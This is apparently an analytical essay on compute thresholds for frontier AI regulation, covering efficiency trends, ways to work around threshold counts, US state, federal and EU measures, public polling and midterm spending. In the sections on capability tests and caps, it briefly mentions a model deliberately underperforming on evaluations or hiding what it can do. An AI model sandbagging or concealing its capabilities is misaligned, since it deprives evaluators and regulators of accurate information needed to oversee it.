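Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. If the compute needed falls by a factor of *r* every year, an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today will take 10²⁶ ÷ *r*ᵗ FLOP after *t* years. It will take 10²⁵ FLOP after log 10 ÷ log *r* years.

| Fall in compute needed per year | Time until a 10²⁶ ability takes 10²⁵ | Compute for that ability after three years |
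|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold | 3.9 years | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 3.7 × 10²⁴ |
| 6-fold | 1.3 years | 4.6 × 10²³ |

Nobody knows which row is right. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. That is a fall of close to 3-fold a year, with a range of about 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold. They measured how well models predicted text, using data up to 2023, so their estimate leaves out most of what developers now do after pretraining. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that those later improvements can raise performance as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. A legislator who sets a threshold therefore cannot know whether it will last four years or little more than one.

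Chips are also getting cheaper. Heim and Koessler cite a finding that the compute a dollar buys from AI chips doubles every 2.1 years. In that time, at the 3-fold rate, an ability that took 10²⁶ operations would come to need only 10²⁵. The chips for it would have cost $70 million at the start. After 2.1 years they would cost $3.5 million, because the developer would need a tenth of the operations at half the price per operation.

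Cheaper compute also pushes more models over the threshold. In July 2024 Heim and Koessler could name only a few above 10²⁵, including GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra. By June 2025 the research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30, using its own estimates where developers had published nothing. The number in December 2026 is higher, but outsiders can't know it exactly because most leading developers keep their training compute secret. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects 165 models above 10²⁵ by the end of 2028, and 81 above 10²⁶, with more crossing each year than the year before.

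An ageing threshold therefore covers a growing number of ordinary models and misses a growing number of capable ones. A regulator cannot fix both problems by moving the threshold, because catching capable small models requires lowering it, while sparing ordinary developers and the officials who read their reports requires raising it. Ansari mentions a recommendation to raise the EU's threshold to 10²⁶, which would reduce the paperwork but leave out more of the capable models.

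### Ways around the count

A compute threshold becomes less effective over time even if everyone is honest. Developers can also make a model more capable in several ways without a matching rise in its official compute total.

One way to get around a compute threshold is to spend the compute after pretraining. Reasoning models learn by reinforcement learning, in which a model repeatedly attempts problems and training rewards the attempts that succeed. Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only pretraining, because later stages usually added about 1 per cent and, among the large models they knew of, never more than about 14 per cent. That advice is outdated now that developers put far more compute into reinforcement learning. The EU's guidance on its own law is safer because it counts all the stages, including the compute used to generate artificial training data.

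No training threshold counts the compute a model uses when it answers. Answering takes about two operations per active parameter per token, so a 100-billion-parameter model that writes 1,000 tokens uses 2 × 10¹⁴ operations. If it reasons for 100,000 tokens first, it uses about a hundred times as many and may solve a much harder problem, yet its training compute stays the same. Hooker warned about this in July 2024, two months before OpenAI released its first reasoning model.

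A company can also avoid the threshold by distilling its own large model into a smaller one that is nearly as good but falls below 10²⁵ FLOP. Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* points out that this may not work in Europe, where regulators can also classify a model by its performance on benchmarks. Developers that distil somebody else's model are harder to regulate, because they may not know how much compute went into the original.

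A newcomer can avoid paying for the expensive stage by starting from an open model, whose weights anyone can download. Suppose a developer publishes a model trained with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and a second company uses another 10 per cent of that compute to improve it. The total is 8.8 × 10²⁴, still under the threshold. If the improvements are worth a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute, the result performs like a model trained with 4 × 10²⁵ to 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That range may be optimistic for any single company, but the official total could still greatly understate the model's ability.

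Finally, a developer could split a run among several cloud providers, so that none of them sees the whole. A law can require the parts to be counted together, but proving that they belong to the same run is harder. Ansari notes that the software for recognising training becomes less accurate when the work is spread out.

Companies' incentive to work around a threshold depends on what it triggers. Few would redesign a training run to avoid filing a report. But if the law forbids training above 10²⁵ FLOP, every frontier company has a financial incentive worth billions of dollars to find ways to train more capable models below that limit, and those methods will still exist when the ban ends.

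### What DeepSeek proved

The Chinese developer DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model built on V3, the following month. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei acknowledged that the company had come close to American frontier models in some respects, and at lower cost.

DeepSeek trained V3, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, on 14.8 trillion tokens. About 37 billion of the parameters are active for each token, so the formula gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of the one in Biden's order. Critics argued that thresholds were obsolete if a model this good could fall below all of them. The example was especially useful to opponents of regulation in Washington because the model was Chinese.

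The critics were right that 10²⁵ no longer separated the best models from the rest. But V3's saving in compute was not very surprising. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released 21 months before V3, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train. If efficiency improved 3-fold a year, an equally good model should have needed about seven times less compute by December 2024. V3 used about six times less and was better than the original GPT-4, so progress was somewhat faster than 3-fold a year, but well within the range in the table above.

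Compute still mattered after DeepSeek's releases, because a company with the same methods and ten times as many chips could train a better model. This is one reason Amodei, whose company competes with DeepSeek, thought the releases made limits on chip sales to China more important. American models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations had also reached most of V3's abilities first, so a government that tested those models would have had months of warning about what V3 could do. But no American threshold could have stopped V3.

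### Changing the number or replacing it

The simplest remedy is to let an agency update the threshold. The European Commission can do so without a new law, and Biden's order gave the same job to the Secretary of Commerce. Heim and Koessler recommend a review at least every couple of months. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, doubt that an agency could keep up. The agency would also have to choose between lowering the threshold as models reach the same ability with less compute and limiting the number of companies covered, and companies would lobby over every change.

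A formula could move the threshold automatically. Hooker suggests covering a fixed top percentage of each year's models, ranked on an index of several measures instead of compute alone. This would limit the workload, but coverage would depend on a model's rank. A model able to help build a biological weapon would no longer be covered once enough higher-ranked models appeared, even though it would be as dangerous as before.

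Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate large AI companies instead of individual models, much as American law regulates banks and insurers whose products change quickly. Ball joined the White House's science office after they wrote the paper, so people who dislike model-based rules have heard the idea. A company could not escape such regulation by moving its compute from pretraining to reasoning, but the rules would miss a small company that distilled or modified a dangerous model.

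According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Anthropic's June 2026 proposal covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. The financial test would exempt most of the smaller developers of the 165 models, so it deals well with the problem of covering too many. The proposal would still miss a model like V3, which falls below the compute threshold, however much its developer earns or spends. Anthropic expects the compute needed for dangerous models to fall and wants to switch eventually to criteria based on capability.

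Amodei's November essay proposes capability criteria for deciding whether to stop a model. Diario TI reports that he prefers them to compute caps and would have a qualified agency such as CAISI set the levels, though he gives no figures. Capability criteria are attractive because they regulate what people are worried about. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* likewise defines pacing by when AI above a given capability level is developed, although Lifland, who works there, favours a compute cap as the tool.

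The main objection to a capability threshold is that nobody can measure a model's capabilities until it is at least partly trained. If a law forbids a certain level of hacking skill, a developer may discover that a model exceeds it only after building the model, and a spy can then steal the weights. An agency could test partly trained versions or extrapolate from the previous model, but Heim and Koessler consider such forecasts highly unreliable. Tests also miss capabilities, because small changes in the wording of a question can change the result and a model may deliberately do badly.

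Al Ramiah and colleagues reject capability tests as the trigger for a pause because testers can look only for dangers they have already thought of. They would instead use tests to recalibrate the compute cap, lowering it when a new model matches an older one with less compute. This is a sensible way to keep the cap effective as training becomes more efficient, but it would need a wide safety margin while the tests remain imprecise.

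OpenAI's perplexity proposal falls somewhere between the two approaches, since developers can track a model's predictions throughout training. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* gives the company's scores as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent model that began solving long-standing open problems in mathematics. The scale is logarithmic, and lower is better. OpenAI expects further "transformative capabilities" between about 0.68 and 0.7, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). These figures come from tests on OpenAI's own code, which its competitors do not have. Like training compute, perplexity does not capture the gains from reasoning at run time.

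Heim and Koessler propose combining compute and capability thresholds, with compute determining which models to test and the results determining what their developers must do. Anthropic's June plan has much the same structure, so Amodei objects to caps, not to compute thresholds in general. The case for a cap depends mainly on whether tests will reveal dangerous abilities early enough to act on. If they will, a cap stops a lot of harmless work for little benefit. If a model could become dangerous between tests, or hide what it can do, only a limit that applies before training offers much protection. A cap is also easier for another country to check than a judgment about capabilities.

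### A technical objection with political uses

Someone who opposes a threshold because it will cost money, or because of competition with China, can truthfully say that the number is arbitrary and going out of date. This objection is convenient because it doesn't require arguing that AI is safe.

In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an AI safety bill with a 10²⁶ threshold, partly because it covered only the largest models when smaller ones might turn out to be as dangerous. A year later he signed a law with the same threshold but much lighter duties. His objection applied equally to both, so the duties probably mattered more to him than the threshold.

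Sponsors can try the same test by offering a critic identical duties with a different trigger. A critic whose real concern is the metric should be interested. But most of the better triggers leave more to an agency's judgment, so opponents can complain about unaccountable officials instead of an arbitrary number. Opponents also get another chance to block the rule, because the agency can set the threshold too high or never set it.

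## Which compute thresholds became law and which were defeated

Governments have made at least half a dozen decisions on compute thresholds since 2023, including Newsom's veto in 2024 and his signature in 2025. The American measures mostly set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations and the EU set it at 10²⁵, so the threshold level alone explains little about which measures survived. They differed much more in what a developer had to do after crossing the threshold and in who could undo the rule.

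### Executive Order 14110

Biden's executive order *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (White House, October 2023) created the first binding compute threshold for AI models in the United States. It set the threshold at 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations, and at 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The lower figure reflects a worry that a small specialised model could help someone design a pathogen.

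The order also required owners of computing clusters with a theoretical maximum of at least 10²⁰ operations per second to report each cluster's location and computing power. A cluster at that threshold would take 10⁶ seconds, or about 12 days, to perform 10²⁶ operations at full speed, and about a month at a more realistic 40 per cent of full speed. The government would therefore have known who could carry out a reportable training run, as well as who said they were planning one.

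The order affected hardly any models at first. *The AI Executive Order*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, cites an official's remark that the administration had set the threshold above existing models but expected the next generation to cross it. This probably made the order easier to issue, since no company had to change a product it was already selling.

A president needs a statute to impose duties on private companies, and Congress had passed none on frontier AI. Biden based his order on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence. Congress has repeatedly widened the Act's definition of national defence, which now includes homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) finds that the order appears to rest mainly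 on section 705, which lets a president demand information from companies "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". The Commerce Department had mostly used that section to survey industries that supply the armed forces, and had last surveyed the AI industry in 1994.

The statute Biden relied on limited what the order could do. Lawfare distinguishes the information-gathering powers he used from the Act's core powers of compulsion, which Congress designed for steel mills and tank factories. Bullock and colleagues conclude that a full licensing system for frontier models would almost certainly need new legislation. Biden may have preferred light duties anyway, but reporting was also the strongest duty he could impose on fairly secure legal footing.

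The Act also affected how officials justified their questions. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a permanent reporting rule in the Federal Register (2024). It argued that makers of military equipment would need frontier models to stay internationally competitive, so the government had to know how many companies were building them and whether to stimulate more development. Officials would also use this survey of defence suppliers to collect the results of safety tests on biological weapons, hacking and self-replication.

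The rule would have required companies to report every quarter on training runs above 10²⁶ operations, including any planned for the next six months, and to answer the department's follow-up questions within 30 days. A company that stopped such work would have had to confirm this for seven more quarters. The department expected the rule to cover between zero and 15 companies and to take them 5,000 hours a year in total. With 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, a small burden for firms that spend tens of millions of dollars on one training run.

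Opponents objected more to the order's legal basis than to its reporting requirements. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican who was working on AI legislation, told Politico that "there's not a national emergency" on AI (*Conservatives prepare attack on Biden's AI order*, 2024). Other critics said the Defense Production Act was for increasing production and Biden was using it to restrict an industry. Bullock and colleagues find these arguments legally dubious, because the Act covers much more than emergencies and the order only required companies to provide information. No court settled the question before the order ended.

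The department had collected some information through a compulsory survey in January 2024 but had not issued a final rule when Trump took office a year later. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, along with 77 other orders and memoranda. Its opening attacks diversity programmes, border policy and "climate extremism" but gives no reason specific to AI. Three days later Trump signed the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which made keeping the American lead the purpose of federal AI policy. According to the National Law Review's *The Impact of AI Executive Order’s Revocation Remains Uncertain*, the new order required his advisers to find anything done under Biden's order that stood in the way of that goal.

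Competition with other countries was therefore the official reason for the new policy, but it probably wasn't why Trump cancelled the old one. The Republican platform had promised in July 2024 to repeal Biden's order, partly because it supposedly imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas", and Trump was cancelling Biden's orders on almost every subject. The Congressional Research Service's *The AI Executive Order and Its Potential Implications for DOD* (2023) had pointed out within weeks of the order that Congress could write parts of it into law, but Congress never did.

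### California's SB 1047

Democratic state senator Scott Wiener's Senate Bill 1047 would have put far heavier duties on developers above the same compute threshold. It covered a model only if training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. The bill also applied to developers that fine-tuned a covered model using at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and spent more than $10 million doing so.

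The cost test would have slowly raised the compute threshold. At the 2024 estimate of about $70 million for 10²⁶ operations, a training run would have needed roughly 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations to cost $100 million. If compute prices halved every 2.1 years, that figure would have been close to 3 × 10²⁶ by late 2026. The rising threshold would have kept small companies out of the bill, but made it more likely to miss capable models trained efficiently.

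Under the bill, before training a covered model, a developer had to secure it against theft, be able to carry out "a full shutdown" (TheWrap, *Newsom Vetoes Artificial Intelligence ‘Safety’ Bill*), and write a safety and security protocol. The developer then had to test whether the model could cause "critical harms". These included cyberattacks and the creation of weapons of mass destruction (Gluck, 2024, *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*). The bill prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm, and required yearly outside audits from 2026.

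Developers would have judged the risk of their own models without needing official approval in advance, but the state attorney general could have sued them for failing to take reasonable care. For a violation that caused death, serious damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10 per cent of the cost of the model's training compute, and 30 per cent for later violations. For a $100 million training run, those limits would have been $10 million and $30 million. CFO Dive also lists whistleblower protections among the bill's provisions, and these later proved much easier to pass.

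Wiener weakened the bill in August 2024 after Anthropic and others asked for changes. He removed a new regulatory agency and criminal penalties for false statements, and narrowed the attorney general's power to sue before harm occurred. Anthropic and Musk then gave the bill cautious support, while Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). The state Senate had passed the original version 32 to 1, and both houses passed the amended version by about three to one.

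### How much the China argument mattered to the veto

Some objections were more about politics than the bill's drafting. Opponents said it would weaken American developers against foreign rivals. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener that it would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that the federal government should handle AI's national-security risks. Wiener replied that the bill applied to anyone who did business in California, so a company could not avoid it by moving to another state. He also cited support from a retired general who had run the Pentagon's AI centre.

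A second objection was about open models. A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot shut down copies on other people's computers and may not know how they are used. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist and AI company founder, wrote an op-ed opposing the bill, which she said would harm American innovation (Fortune, 2024). She was especially worried that the shutdown duty and possible liability would discourage companies from publishing models that universities and small firms depend on. The final version limited the shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control but kept the liability.

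The third objection was that states should leave AI regulation to the federal government. Eight California Democrats in the U.S. House asked Newsom to veto the bill. They argued that federal scientists had not yet developed the tests and standards it relied on, that the bill would hurt open-source work, and that companies might leave the state. Their letter was probably harder for Newsom to ignore than OpenAI's because it came from his own party.

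In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objects mainly that the bill selected models by cost and compute without considering how people used them. It would impose strict standards on "even the most basic functions" of a large model, but not on a small model used for critical decisions or with sensitive data. He also fears that the bill would give the public a false sense of security. He does not mention China or open-source software. He rejects the view that California should not regulate national-security risks, though he notes that a federal institute was already developing guidance on them. He says a California-only approach may be justified, especially if Congress does nothing.

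Newsom does care about competitiveness, and he opens his veto message by boasting that California has 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. But he may be more afraid of losing companies to Texas than of losing the lead to China. Earlier that month, he told a Salesforce conference that the bill could have a chilling effect on open-source developers, so that objection seems to have reached him even though he left it out of the message.

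The open-source objection therefore probably mattered more to Newsom than the China argument. He explicitly rejected the idea that only the federal government could act. A veto message is a poor guide to private motives, and companies that lobbied him may have raised China privately. But there were enough other reasons for a veto that the China argument need not have been decisive. Newsom had also signed more than a dozen AI bills in the previous 30 days, so he was not against AI regulation in general.

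Governor Newsom's veto defeated SB 1047 even though most legislators supported the bill. An override required two-thirds of each house. The Assembly vote had fallen short of that, and California's legislature had not overridden a governor in more than forty years.

### What California, New York and Illinois passed instead

After the veto, Newsom asked Li and two other academics to lead a study of frontier AI. The resulting report, by Bommasani and colleagues, recommended published safety practices, whistleblower protections, outside evaluation and a system for reporting incidents. It said little about making developers liable for disasters. Bommasani and colleagues argued that governments knew too little about how companies tested and protected their models, and that better information would help governments decide whether to regulate further.

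Wiener's second bill, SB 53, followed much of this advice. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total. The heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, who must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally. All frontier developers must report serious safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death. Wiener dropped the shutdown duty, the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models and the special penalties for harm from his first bill. The final version of SB 53 also omits the audits that an early draft required.

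The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million. Anthropic endorsed the bill, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, a year after his veto. It took effect in January 2026.

SB 53 is a little stronger than a pure disclosure law because large developers must follow the plans they publish. If a company's plan promises to delay a model that fails certain safety tests, the state can fine the company for releasing it anyway. But the company writes the plan and can change it as long as it publishes the change and its reasons. A careful company might therefore face stricter requirements than a careless one.

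New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act lost similar provisions after the legislature had passed it. The version that both houses approved in June 2025 had compute and cost tests like those of SB 1047. It would have forbidden developers to deploy a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul insisted on changes before she signed it in December. The final version closely follows California's law, omits the ban on deployment, and caps penalties at $1 million and $3 million. However, it gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident and creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee them. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

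Illinois followed with SB 315 in 2026. When Bommasani and colleagues published their report in 2025, legislators in Illinois and New York were considering mandatory annual audits by outsiders. These would go further than the California and New York laws because an outsider would check whether the developer was following its published plan. The developer would still decide whether to release a model.

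### The European Union's threshold

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in 2021, regulated AI mostly by its use, such as hiring or policing. ChatGPT's release in late 2022 convinced many members of the European Parliament that the law also needed rules for the underlying general-purpose models.

France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models in November 2023, when negotiations on the EU's AI Act were almost over. They wanted developers to follow codes of conduct, with no penalties at first. Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, young companies that their governments hoped would compete with American developers, had lobbied against binding rules. Blocking the law in the Council would have taken at least four states with more than 35 per cent of the EU's population. The three countries have nearly half, so they needed only one more government.

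The December 2023 compromise put light transparency duties on most general-purpose models and heavier duties on models presumed to pose systemic risk, with the threshold set at 10²⁵ FLOP. No European model exceeded that threshold at the time, and GPT-4 was the only model widely thought to do so. Mistral could therefore support rules that would mostly burden its larger competitors, at least until it trained a model above the threshold itself. The member states unanimously approved the final text in February 2024, although French officials kept complaining about it.

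The European argument was also about competitiveness, but the leading rival was American. Governments feared that Europe would be regulating technology it bought from others. Because of that fear, the law imposed heavy duties on fewer companies, but it still passed. Biden's officials also set their threshold above the compute used to train existing models, which suggests that a rule is easier to adopt when it does not yet cover the companies with the most influence over the decision.

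Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines for applying the law, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model crossing 10²⁵ FLOP or of learning that it will, which may be before training begins. A company that modifies somebody else's model generally takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. A company that improves an open model with 10 per cent more compute would therefore usually avoid those duties, even if the result is much more capable.

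The duties began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them with fines until August 2026. It can now fine a developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the fine could be €1.5 billion, over a thousand times California's maximum for one violation. The Commission can also order a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market, but it cannot stop a model from being trained elsewhere.

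### The federal bill that stalled

Apart from the Sanders–Casar pause, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill comes closest to prior approval among these measures, because it would make participation in the Energy Department's tests a condition of deployment. But the bill does not explicitly require models to pass them, and it leaves licensing for Congress to consider later.

The bill was weaker than what its sponsors had proposed two years earlier. In May 2023 Altman told Blumenthal's subcommittee that the government should consider licensing the most capable models. That September, Hawley and Blumenthal published an outline for a law under which an independent body would license developers of advanced models. By 2025 neither the White House nor most of the industry wanted licensing, and the senators' bill only left it open as a possibility. The bill has stalled in committee.

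One stalled bill is weak evidence of how Congress views compulsory testing, because most bills never leave committee, regardless of their content. The FRONTIER Act, which would impose lighter duties, has not become law either.

### Disclosure, liability and approval

The table lists the measures whose duties and thresholds can be compared. New York's law appears twice because Hochul changed it so much.

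| Measure | Threshold | What a developer had to do | Arguments used | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, 2023 | 10²⁶ operations; 10²³ for biological models | Report training plans, security and test results | For: national defence. Against: misuse of a wartime statute | Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| SB 1047, 2024 | 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | Take reasonable care, be able to shut the model down, accept audits and penalties for harm | For: preventing catastrophes. Against: open source, competitiveness, federal authority | Newsom vetoed it |
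| SB 53, 2025 | 10²⁶ operations; more duties above $500 million in revenue | Publish and follow a safety plan, report incidents | For: transparency. Against: a patchwork of state laws | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act, June 2025 version | 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | Withhold models that pose an unreasonable risk | For: preventing catastrophes. Against: innovation, conflicting state laws | Hochul had it rewritten |
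| RAISE Act, final version | 10²⁶ operations; main duties above $500 million in revenue | Publish and follow a safety plan, report incidents within 72 hours | For: consistency with California. Against: federal authority | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Test the model, reduce risks, secure it, report incidents | For: systemic risk. Against: European competitiveness | In force; fines possible since August 2026 |
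| Hawley–Blumenthal bill, 2025 | More than 10²⁶ operations | Submit to federal testing before deployment | For: loss of control, foreign misuse. Against: burden on developers, delay | Stalled in committee |

Bills seem to become law when they require developers to disclose information, and to fail when they impose liability or require prior approval. This pattern fits the American states well. California and New York each began with a bill that would have punished developers for unreasonable risks, and each ended with a law that mostly requires them to publish plans and report incidents.

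Legislators in both states had voted for the stronger version, but the governors stopped it. Companies could lobby each governor individually, and each governor would get the blame if an employer left. These two cases don't show that elected legislatures will reject liability for AI developers. A state with a more willing governor might well pass a bill like SB 1047.

Executive Order 14110 lasted less than 15 months, even though it required developers only to report information. The light duty made the order easier to issue but did not protect it from the next president. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, issued in January 2025, required export licences for some model weights trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It lasted only until May. SB 53 is safer because repealing it would take a vote of the California legislature, although a federal law could still preempt it.

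The EU fits the pattern least well, since its law requires developers to reduce risks and lets officials remove a model from the market. Europe has no single official with a veto, and the companies that faced the heaviest duties were mostly foreign. Even so, a developer can release a model above the threshold without the Commission's prior approval, and the Commission has to find a problem before it can intervene.

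There is much less evidence on prior approval than on liability. Neither SB 1047 nor the June version of the RAISE Act required a licence, and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill has not had a floor vote. Licensing has so far failed at the drafting stage, when sponsors decided what they had a chance of passing, so nobody knows how many legislators would vote for it.

Disclosure laws also changed little for the largest developers, an advantage that later proposals may lack. By 2025 these developers already published their own safety plans, so SB 53 mostly required them to continue. A rule that stops a company from releasing a profitable model costs it far more, so the company will fight harder.

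In 2024 Belfield expected regulation to tighten in stages, from notification to risk assessments before training and eventually to approval by a regulator, as with rocket launches or dangerous biological experiments. The federal government has since dropped even notification. California's and New York's laws require safety plans and incident reports but no advance notice of training runs. Incident reports may give legislators a reason to go further, but if they show few serious incidents, opponents would use them to argue for leaving the laws as they are.

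## Public support, money and votes

Two governors and a president stopped, weakened or revoked frontier AI measures that most American voters would probably have kept. In surveys from 2025 and 2026, large majorities wanted companies to develop AI more slowly or under stricter rules.

### Polls on speed and safety

The best-known figure is that 80 per cent of American adults want the government to "maintain rules for AI safety and data security", even if AI develops more slowly. It comes from a survey that Gallup conducted with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that works on technological competition with China. Longterm Wiki's *Failed and Stalled AI Policy Proposals* dates the interviews to between 25 April and 5 May 2025. Nine per cent of respondents preferred developing AI as quickly as possible with fewer rules, and 11 per cent were unsure. Support for rules was 88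 per cent among Democrats and 79 per cent among both Republicans and independents.

The wording probably raised the number. "Maintain" implies that the rules already exist, and people tend to favour keeping what they have. The question also combined AI safety with data security, so someone worried about stolen medical records would give the same answer as someone worried about losing control of AI. Nor did the question specify how much slower development would be, and someone who would accept a few weeks of testing might well oppose the Sanders–Casar pause.

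A second figure is harder to trace. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, cites it in his analysis of the midterms: 67 per cent of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly and 2 per cent too slowly. He does not name the survey, but the figure is plausible because other pollsters got similar results. In September 2026 the Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research found that 64 per cent of adults thought AI was developing "too fast", 27 per cent "about right" and 8 per cent "too slow", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). About three-quarters of Democrats chose "too fast", but only about half of Republicans did. An earlier YouGov poll for the Economist put the overall "too fast" share at 71 per cent, as TechRadar's *New study finds most Americans think the pace of AI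 development is* reports.

Some voters say they would go much further than the states have. Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds* describes a survey from early 2025 by the AI Policy Institute, a group that campaigns for AI rules. Seventy-three per cent supported compulsory safety measures and approval by a government board before deployment. But the only alternative offered was no rules for developers, which 7 per cent chose. A third option resembling California's disclosure law might have drawn many of the 73 per cent.

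### Adding China to the question

Opponents of regulation could object that these questions leave out their main concern, losing the lead to countries like China. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports a poll that included it. A Democratic and a Republican polling firm surveyed 1,001 registered voters on 12–15 December 2025, with a margin of error of 3 points. Eight in ten favoured a careful approach to manage potential risks to the United States, and two in ten preferred rapid advancement "to stay ahead of countries like China".

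The 2025 Axios Harris poll, which did not mention China in its question, found almost the same division. In that poll, 77 per cent wanted companies to develop AI slowly and get it right the first time, while 23 per cent wanted faster breakthroughs even if that meant mistakes, according to Axios' *Americans to business* (2025). But the Fox question did not tell voters that being careful would put China ahead, so they could easily assume that America would stay in front anyway.

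In a survey from 2024 or earlier, the America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling project, asked people whether they preferred policies that would let Americans develop AI as quickly as possible. It then had them consider the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI and asked again. Support for rapid development rose by 14 points, to 33 per cent, while 50 per cent still wanted limits.

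| Survey | What the faster option offered | Chose caution or limits | Chose speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, spring 2025 | Quicker development with fewer rules | 80% | 9% |
| Axios Harris, 2025 | Earlier breakthroughs, with mistakes | 77% | 23% |
| Fox News, December 2025 | Staying ahead of countries like China | About 80% | About 20% |
| America's New Majority Project, 2024 or earlier | Quicker development, after a warning about China | 50% | 33%, up from 19% |

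None of these surveys randomly assigned half its respondents to read the China argument, so none can measure the argument's effect by comparing those who read it with those who did not. The 14-point rise could be too high or too low, because people who answer the same question twice may guess what the pollster hopes to hear, or stick to their first answer to seem consistent. Respondents also heard only one side, while in a real campaign opponents would reply. The survey still suggests that the China argument can move a fair number of people without producing a majority for speed.

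Americans care about leading in AI, but more of them think it important to keep AI under human control. Mollenkamp's *Winning the AI 'arms race' holds appeal for both parties* reports that 37 per cent of respondents to a RAND survey in spring 2025 rated American leadership in AI "critical". In the AP-NORC poll, slightly under half thought it extremely or very important for the government to compete with China on AI, while about eight in ten said the same of keeping AI under human control. Respondents rated each goal separately, so the poll doesn't show which one they would give up.

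### Why agreement produces no law

A senator risks little by ignoring an opinion held by 80 per cent of voters if hardly any of them vote on it. *The Coming AI Backlash* (McGuire, 2026) notes that AI did not appear on Gallup's list of the most important issues to voters. In an AP-NORC survey before the midterms, the economy and living costs came well ahead of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026).

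Voters who agree on caution may also disagree about what the government should do. When Fox News asked who should oversee AI, 28 per cent chose the technology industry, 26 per cent state governments and 24 per cent Congress. That is bad news for a sponsor of a federal law, because about three-quarters of voters did not choose Congress. Neither party would obviously gain votes from the issue either. In an NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters in early 2026, 20 per cent thought Republicans would handle AI well, 19 per cent said Democrats, and 33 per cent said neither party would.

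AI companies hold much firmer opinions than the public. A strict rule could cost each of a handful of developers billions of dollars, while its benefits would be spread across everyone in amounts nobody would notice. Developers therefore have good reason to pay for lobbyists and campaigns, and they only have to block the rule at one veto point.

### The AI industry's two election funds

The industry also spent money on both sides of the AI regulation debate in the midterms, mostly through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums but may not coordinate their spending with candidates. Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025, wants light federal regulation. Its backers include Greg Brockman of OpenAI and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Public First, which started a few months later to oppose it, wants stricter rules. Amodei gave Public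 First $1 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave millions to a related non-profit on condition that none of the money went to elections.

Public First, which wants stricter AI rules, spent more on the midterms than Leading the Future. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026) reports that Public First spent more than $63 million, by its own count, and Leading the Future spent at least $54 million. Ten of Public First's 17 congressional candidates won, compared with 41 of Leading the Future's 48, though two of Leading the Future's races are still uncalled. Leading the Future's success rate is weak evidence of influence because it backed many candidates in safe seats.

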